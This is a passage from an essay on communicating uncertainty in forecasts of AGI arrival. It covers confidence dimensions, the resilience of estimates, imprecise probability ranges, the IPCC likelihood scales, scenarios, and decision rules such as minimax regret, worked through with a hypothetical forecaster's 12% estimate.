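*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) divides a forecaster's confidence into three parts. *Reliability of available evidence* is how far the forecast depends on facts about the case rather than on the forecaster's starting assumptions. *Range of reasonable opinion* is how far apart sensible people's probabilities could be. *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the forecast would probably change with further study in the time available.

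George W. Bush's decision about a Syrian reactor in 2007 shows why the time available matters. American analysts felt virtually certain that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the rest of the programme, so the director of the CIA told Bush that he had low confidence in the judgement. The reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, and Bush chose not to attack it.

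In the autumn of 2010 Obama also asked for more evidence about the compound where bin Laden might be living. By the following spring the analysts had run out of practical ways to get it, and his advisers still disagreed about the odds that bin Laden was there. Obama ordered the raid anyway, because he would learn little more by waiting and the people in the compound might leave.

There is little reliable evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and opinions vary widely, but new information could change the forecasts quickly. Lifland and colleagues changed their dates after METR had spent eleven weeks inside one company. Ord doubts that the uncertainty will be resolved before transformative AI arrives. Forecasts could change quickly even if he is right, since a year's evidence could move Helen from 12% to 30% and still leave her far from certain.

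Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials can use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals three imaginary decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. They randomly varied the probability, the amount of reliable evidence, the disagreement among analysts, and whether further study could change the assessment. Each of these affected the officials' answers. When further study could change the assessment, officials were about equally willing to wait whether or not the analysts agreed. When further study couldn't change it, disagreement raised their average willingness to wait from 4.3 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale.

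In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one on all three kinds of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. The experiments show that people understand the distinctions, but not that knowing them improves people's decisions.

In standard decision theory, a 12% chance justifies the same action whether the evidence behind it is good or bad. But Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that many people think a state should have concrete evidence before it harms anyone. A jury, for example, shouldn't convict someone just because he seems very likely to be guilty. Narayanan and Kapoor object to extinction forecasts on similar grounds. A forecaster who wants to justify a restriction on AI should therefore describe the evidence as well as the odds.

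### How far the estimate might move

Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving an exact probability and then saying how *resilient* it is, meaning how little it would change with more thought or evidence. In one of his examples, a forecaster gives a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan and says she would expect her estimate to move by 6 points after another five hours' work. Alternatively, she could say how far a better forecaster's estimate might be from hers, for example that she is 95% sure the median of a group of superforecasters would lie between 0% and 45%. This second method is less useful for the risk of human extinction from AI, because people disagree about who the better forecasters are.

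Helen's expected movement of 9 points has to be consistent with her 12%. Perhaps she sees a one in four chance that the coming year's evidence will raise her estimate to 30%, and a three in four chance that it will lower it to 6%:

$$0.25 \times 30\% + 0.75 \times 6\% = 12\%$$

Her forecast would rise by 18 points or fall by 6, and the average size of the change, weighted by probability, is 9 points. If the sum had been 15%, she would already have a reason to forecast 15%.

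After a year, anyone can check whether Helen's estimate changed about as much as she expected, without waiting for AGI to arrive. With many such forecasts, she could find out whether she usually underestimates how much she will change her mind. But this tests only how well she predicts her own opinions. A forecaster who says 12% every year, and expects to keep saying it, will pass the test whether or not 12% is a good estimate.

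Fischhoff's *Communicating Uncertainty* explains that some experts avoid stating their uncertainty in numbers because they feel it conveys more precision than they have. Lewis thinks rounding is a bad remedy. Rounding 12% to 10% makes the figure a sixth smaller, and the error carries through every later calculation. The rounding study found clear losses of accuracy mainly among skilled forecasters, but Lewis suspects that others also lose a little, too little for the study to detect. Someone who can't reliably tell a 42% chance from a 43% chance may still lean slightly in the right direction.

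He assumes that the last digit contains some information, which nobody has shown for forecasts of AGI. Some listeners will also assume that anyone who says "12%" instead of "about one in ten" must be an expert. Helen's note about movement should correct this impression, as long as people repeat it with the number. Lewis wouldn't take this trouble over everything; a person going into town can just tell a friend she'll be back in about a quarter of an hour.

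### Ranges of probability

If Helen feels that the evidence doesn't support 12% any more than 8% or 20%, she could use an *imprecise probability*, such as 3–30%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a belief as a committee in which each member holds one exact probability that fits the evidence. Different starting estimates, updated on the same seventy years without AGI, gave chances of 1% to 12%, which form a range of this kind.

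One argument for ranges is that being undecided differs from being indifferent. Suppose Helen can't choose between £100 if AGI arrives by 2030 and £100 if she draws a red ball from a bag in which 12 of the 100 balls are red. If she were indifferent, adding £1 to either prize would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose with the extra £1, no single probability describes her belief.

Friedman and Zeckhauser reply in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that anyone can reduce a range to one number. For example, if every figure from 3% to 30% seems equally credible, the average is 16.5%. Keynes would ask why Helen should treat them as equally credible.

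Ranges can make it harder to learn from evidence. If *p* is the probability before the evidence, and the evidence is *L* times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't, the new probability is

$$\frac{Lp}{Lp + 1 - p}$$

Suppose *L* is 5. Helen's 3% becomes 13% and her 30% becomes 68%. Every member of her committee now thinks AGI more likely, but the range has grown from 27 percentage points to 55. Much stronger evidence would narrow the range. If *L* were 1,000, all their estimates would be above 96%.

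Someone who says "anything from 0% to 100%" can never learn, because the formula leaves 0% at 0% and 100% at 100%, and the numbers in between still fill the whole range, however strong the evidence. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is general. Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that it doesn't arise for a large class of imprecise beliefs. Forecasters can avoid the worst of it by keeping their ranges away from 0% and 100%. If *L* were 1,000, a range of 1–99% would rise to 91% or more.

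Evidence can even turn an exact probability into a range. Suppose a quizmaster takes a statement you know nothing about. He writes the correct verdict, "true" or "false", on the heads side of a fair coin and the wrong one on the tails side. He then paints over the markings that show which side is heads and tosses the coin. It lands with "true" facing up.

Before the toss, you gave heads a probability of exactly 50%. Now you know the coin landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so you think the chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%. You would have ended up with the same range if "false" had landed face up, so you could have known in advance that the toss would leave you less sure. Some philosophers think this shows that ranges are a faulty way to represent belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that each member of the committee has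 reasoned correctly, and that they now disagree about the coin because they already disagreed about the statement.

Ranges also make it harder to choose. The philosopher Adam Elga devised a problem with two bets on a coin that works just as well with AGI. Bet A loses £10 if AGI arrives by 2040 and wins £15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins £15 if AGI arrives by 2040 and loses £10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of £5. Anyone with a single probability would take at least one of them, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. But someone with a range of 30–70% might refuse both and give up the guaranteed £5, because each bet is worth taking at some probabilities in that range and not at others.

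Elga concluded that rational people should have exact probabilities. He acknowledged that other philosophers had found rules for using ranges that forbid refusing both bets in his example. But those rules lead to odd choices in other cases, and some defenders of ranges think refusing both bets is reasonable. Bradley applied ranges to decisions about climate change in a doctoral thesis. He called his conclusions "largely negative" because deciding under such severe uncertainty is always difficult.

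### Separate words for likelihood and confidence

Hundreds of scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave them two scales for stating uncertainty. The likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and each term stands for a range of probabilities. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

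The two scales prevent a common confusion between likelihood and confidence. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant a 90% chance, or a 60% chance on which most analysts agreed. Using the panel's scales, the agencies would have had to state likelihood and confidence separately.

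However, the likelihood terms are broad. *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, a page from a Canadian climate assessment that uses the same scales, defines "likely" as 66% to 100%. "Unlikely" covers everything up to 33%, so Helen would use the same word for 3%, 12% and 30%. Readers also tend to take "very likely" to mean 65–75%, though the panel defines it as above 90%. Putting the number beside the word would solve both problems.

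Almost every forecast of AGI would be labelled "low confidence", so the label wouldn't help readers compare them. It would be more useful in a report that also forecast next year's AI test scores, where the evidence is much better, because readers could see which forecasts were safer to rely on.

### Talking to people who reject the numbers

Some listeners will dismiss Helen's forecast as soon as they hear a percentage. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discusses this problem in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). He thinks many conversations about AI risk fail because some people report whatever their own model of the future implies, while others first adjust for flaws in their model that they can't identify.

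Ngo imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 90%. The listener, who assumes that this figure already allows for unknown flaws in the reasoning behind it, replies that nobody can predict the future so well. They then argue about whether such confidence is possible and never discuss the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning about the dangers of AI.

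Ngo thinks it is reasonable to adjust for unknown flaws. If people two hundred years ago had been asked whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023, they would have compared it with every science they could imagine and probably missed computer science. This resembles Shackle's point about outcomes that nobody has listed, but Ngo thinks people can still estimate how much to adjust. They can base the estimate on how long someone has studied a subject and how many of her earlier predictions came true.

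He advises people to describe their models instead of making claims about the world. "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" is easier to discuss than "we're all going to die". He also advises them to choose words that would remain true whether they adjusted a little or a lot for unknown flaws in those models, and to explain what any number leaves out.

A forecaster who allows for a faulty model still has to say what she expects if it is faulty. Suppose her model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong. If she would then put the risk at 10%, her overall figure is

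$$0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 66\%$$

If she thinks catastrophe is 50% likely if the model is wrong, her overall figure is 78%. Commenters on Ngo's post made the same point, that doubting a gloomy model is reassuring only if you have another reason for optimism. Ngo admits that people often treat all their doubt about a model as probability of no catastrophe, which he calls unprincipled.

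Another commenter argued that much of this disagreement goes beyond misunderstanding, because some people reject this whole way of reasoning about AI. Ngo accepts that some differences are deep but thinks they often matter little once people discuss the details. His phrasing helps to start that discussion, but, as he notes, a listener could take "vanishingly few paths" to mean a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of catastrophe. A minister setting a budget would still have to ask which one was meant.

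### Scenarios without probabilities

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures but does not assess how likely they are. In *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, AI progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

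The scenarios assume no new action by the British government, so that departments can test their policies against them. A department planning to retrain office workers could ask what would happen to its scheme in each scenario. Job losses affect only certain sectors in Slow Burn, but in Transformation Economy they are widespread and most of the profits go abroad. In Open Frontier, AI displaces many workers and causes serious harm even though progress has slowed. A department that looked only at Helen's 12% might not prepare for such disruption during a slowdown.

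Like Kay and King, the Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it thinks nobody can resolve by calculating probabilities. The Bank of England also turned to scenarios after Bernanke advised it to drop its fan charts. The retraining department can use scenarios to find weaknesses in its scheme, but it also needs some idea of how likely those weaknesses are to matter before it decides how much to spend on fixing them.

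### A decision worked through

Suppose a government can prepare for AGI at a cost of 10, in billions of pounds. If AGI comes early, by the end of 2030, a government that hasn't prepared loses 100, and one that has prepared loses nothing more. If AGI doesn't come early, preparing turns out to be a waste. With *p* as the chance that it comes early, the expected cost of being unprepared is 100*p*. Preparing is therefore worthwhile if

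$$100p > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 10\%$$

The government doesn't need to know *p* exactly, as long as it knows which side of 10% it is on.

| Forecast | Expected cost of preparing | Expected cost of not preparing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3% | 10 | 1 to 3 | Don't prepare |
| 20–50% | 10 | 20 to 50 | Prepare |
| 3–30% | 10 | 3 to 30 | Depends on where in the range |

Forecasters who disagree about whether a probability is closer to 20% or 50% don't need to settle on a figure, because any figure in that range supports preparing. If their estimates run from 3% to 30%, the disagreement could change whether they should prepare, so they need to narrow the range unless they have another way to choose.

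*Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (Manski, 2013) describes two rules for choices of this kind, *maximin* and *minimax regret*. Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is a cost of 10 if the government prepares and 100 if it doesn't, so it prepares. Under minimax regret, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a result is than what the best choice in hindsight would have given.

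| Choice | Regret if AGI comes early | Regret if it doesn't | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Don't prepare | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The government again prepares. But neither rule depends on how likely early AGI is, so under both the government would prepare even if the chance were one in a million. Under the regret rule, it would pay anything up to 50 to avoid the loss of 100.

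The government can instead apply the regret rule to the expected costs at each end of the forecast range. If the right figure is 3%, a government that prepares spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 3, so its regret is 7. If the right figure is 30%, a government that doesn't prepare has an expected loss of 30 that it could have avoided for 10, so its regret is 20. Not preparing has the larger possible regret, so the government prepares. It wouldn't prepare if the forecast were 1–3%. If the forecast were still 3–30% but the government could buy part of the protection for a proportional part of the price, it would buy about three quarters of it under this rule.

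Used this way, the regret rule contains a hidden probability. For a range from *a* to *b*, it recommends preparing whenever

$$100b - 10 > 10 - 100a, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{a+b}{2} > 10\%$$

This is the same as acting on the middle of the range, which for 3–30% is 16.5%. But someone who thinks in multiples would put the middle at about 9.5%, roughly three times 3% and a third of 30%, and wouldn't prepare. Helen may give a range to avoid choosing a number, but someone else then has to choose one.

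How far her estimate might move also affects the decision. If Helen's 12% won't change, the government should prepare now, at a cost of 10 instead of an expected 12. But suppose her estimate will become either 30% or 6% within a year, with the chances given earlier, and the government can still prepare then. It would spend 10 in the first case and accept an expected loss of 6 in the second:

$$0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 6 = 7$$

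Waiting for the evidence is therefore better than preparing now, although the probability is still 12%. The saving of 3 disappears if there is a 3% chance that the government will decide to prepare next year but AGI will arrive before it has finished. Bush had time to wait because the Syrian reactor was years from completing its work, but a government that needs several years to prepare for AGI by 2030 probably doesn't.

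### Probabilities hidden in scenarios

Datascienceconfidential objected that Kay and King need a judgement of likelihood to pick their reference narrative, and the same objection applies to choosing scenarios. When the Government Office for Science made its first set in 2023, it identified five main uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It dropped those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted to choose the final five. Calling a combination implausible is a judgement that its probability is low. *AI Scenarios 2030* also states that AI systems will "likely" work with even more autonomy by 2030.

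The office has a partial defence, because its experts voted for the most diverse and informative scenarios rather than the most likely, and some combinations may be self-contradictory regardless of the odds. Deciding that a future is too unlikely to plan for takes only a rough judgement, which Keynes would allow. So the objection shows that people need some sense of likelihood to choose scenarios, but not that they need exact probabilities.

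Readers may also assign their own probabilities without noticing. Someone who treats the five scenarios as equally likely gives Take-Off a 20% chance, while someone who treats slower, continued and accelerating progress as equally likely gives it 33%, because it is the only scenario with accelerating progress. The office intended neither figure. If it had written a second scenario with accelerating progress, the first reader's probability of accelerating progress would have risen from 20% to 33%, even though that reader had learned nothing more about AI.

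The office would find it difficult to publish a probability for each scenario, because it expects the real future to mix elements of several. But it could publish probabilities for the three rates of progress, which don't overlap. Karger and colleagues similarly asked economists for the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress before asking about growth. With both, readers could use the office's scenarios to test their plans and the probabilities to decide how much to spend on each plan.

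### What each form suits

Helen should choose the form of her forecast to suit what her readers have to do. Probabilities spread over a range of years suit people planning a career or a long project, since they can look up the chance for the years that matter to them. A single date works only if almost all the probability falls close to it, which isn't true of any of the AGI forecasts discussed here.

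A government facing a specific decision needs a probability for a stated period. If it could delay the decision, Helen should also say how much her estimate is likely to change and by when. If it has to defend the decision to people who will lose from it, she should describe the evidence and the disagreement too.

A range suits a panel that can't agree, as long as the whole range falls on one side of the threshold for action. If it doesn't, the panel should also say which single figure it would act on. The climate panel's two scales suit a long report whose many authors need a shared vocabulary for evidence of very different quality. Those authors should still print the numbers next to the words.

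Ngo's phrasing is best for a first conversation with someone who distrusts the numbers. Scenarios are most useful early, while a department is still looking for ways its plan could fail and can easily change it.
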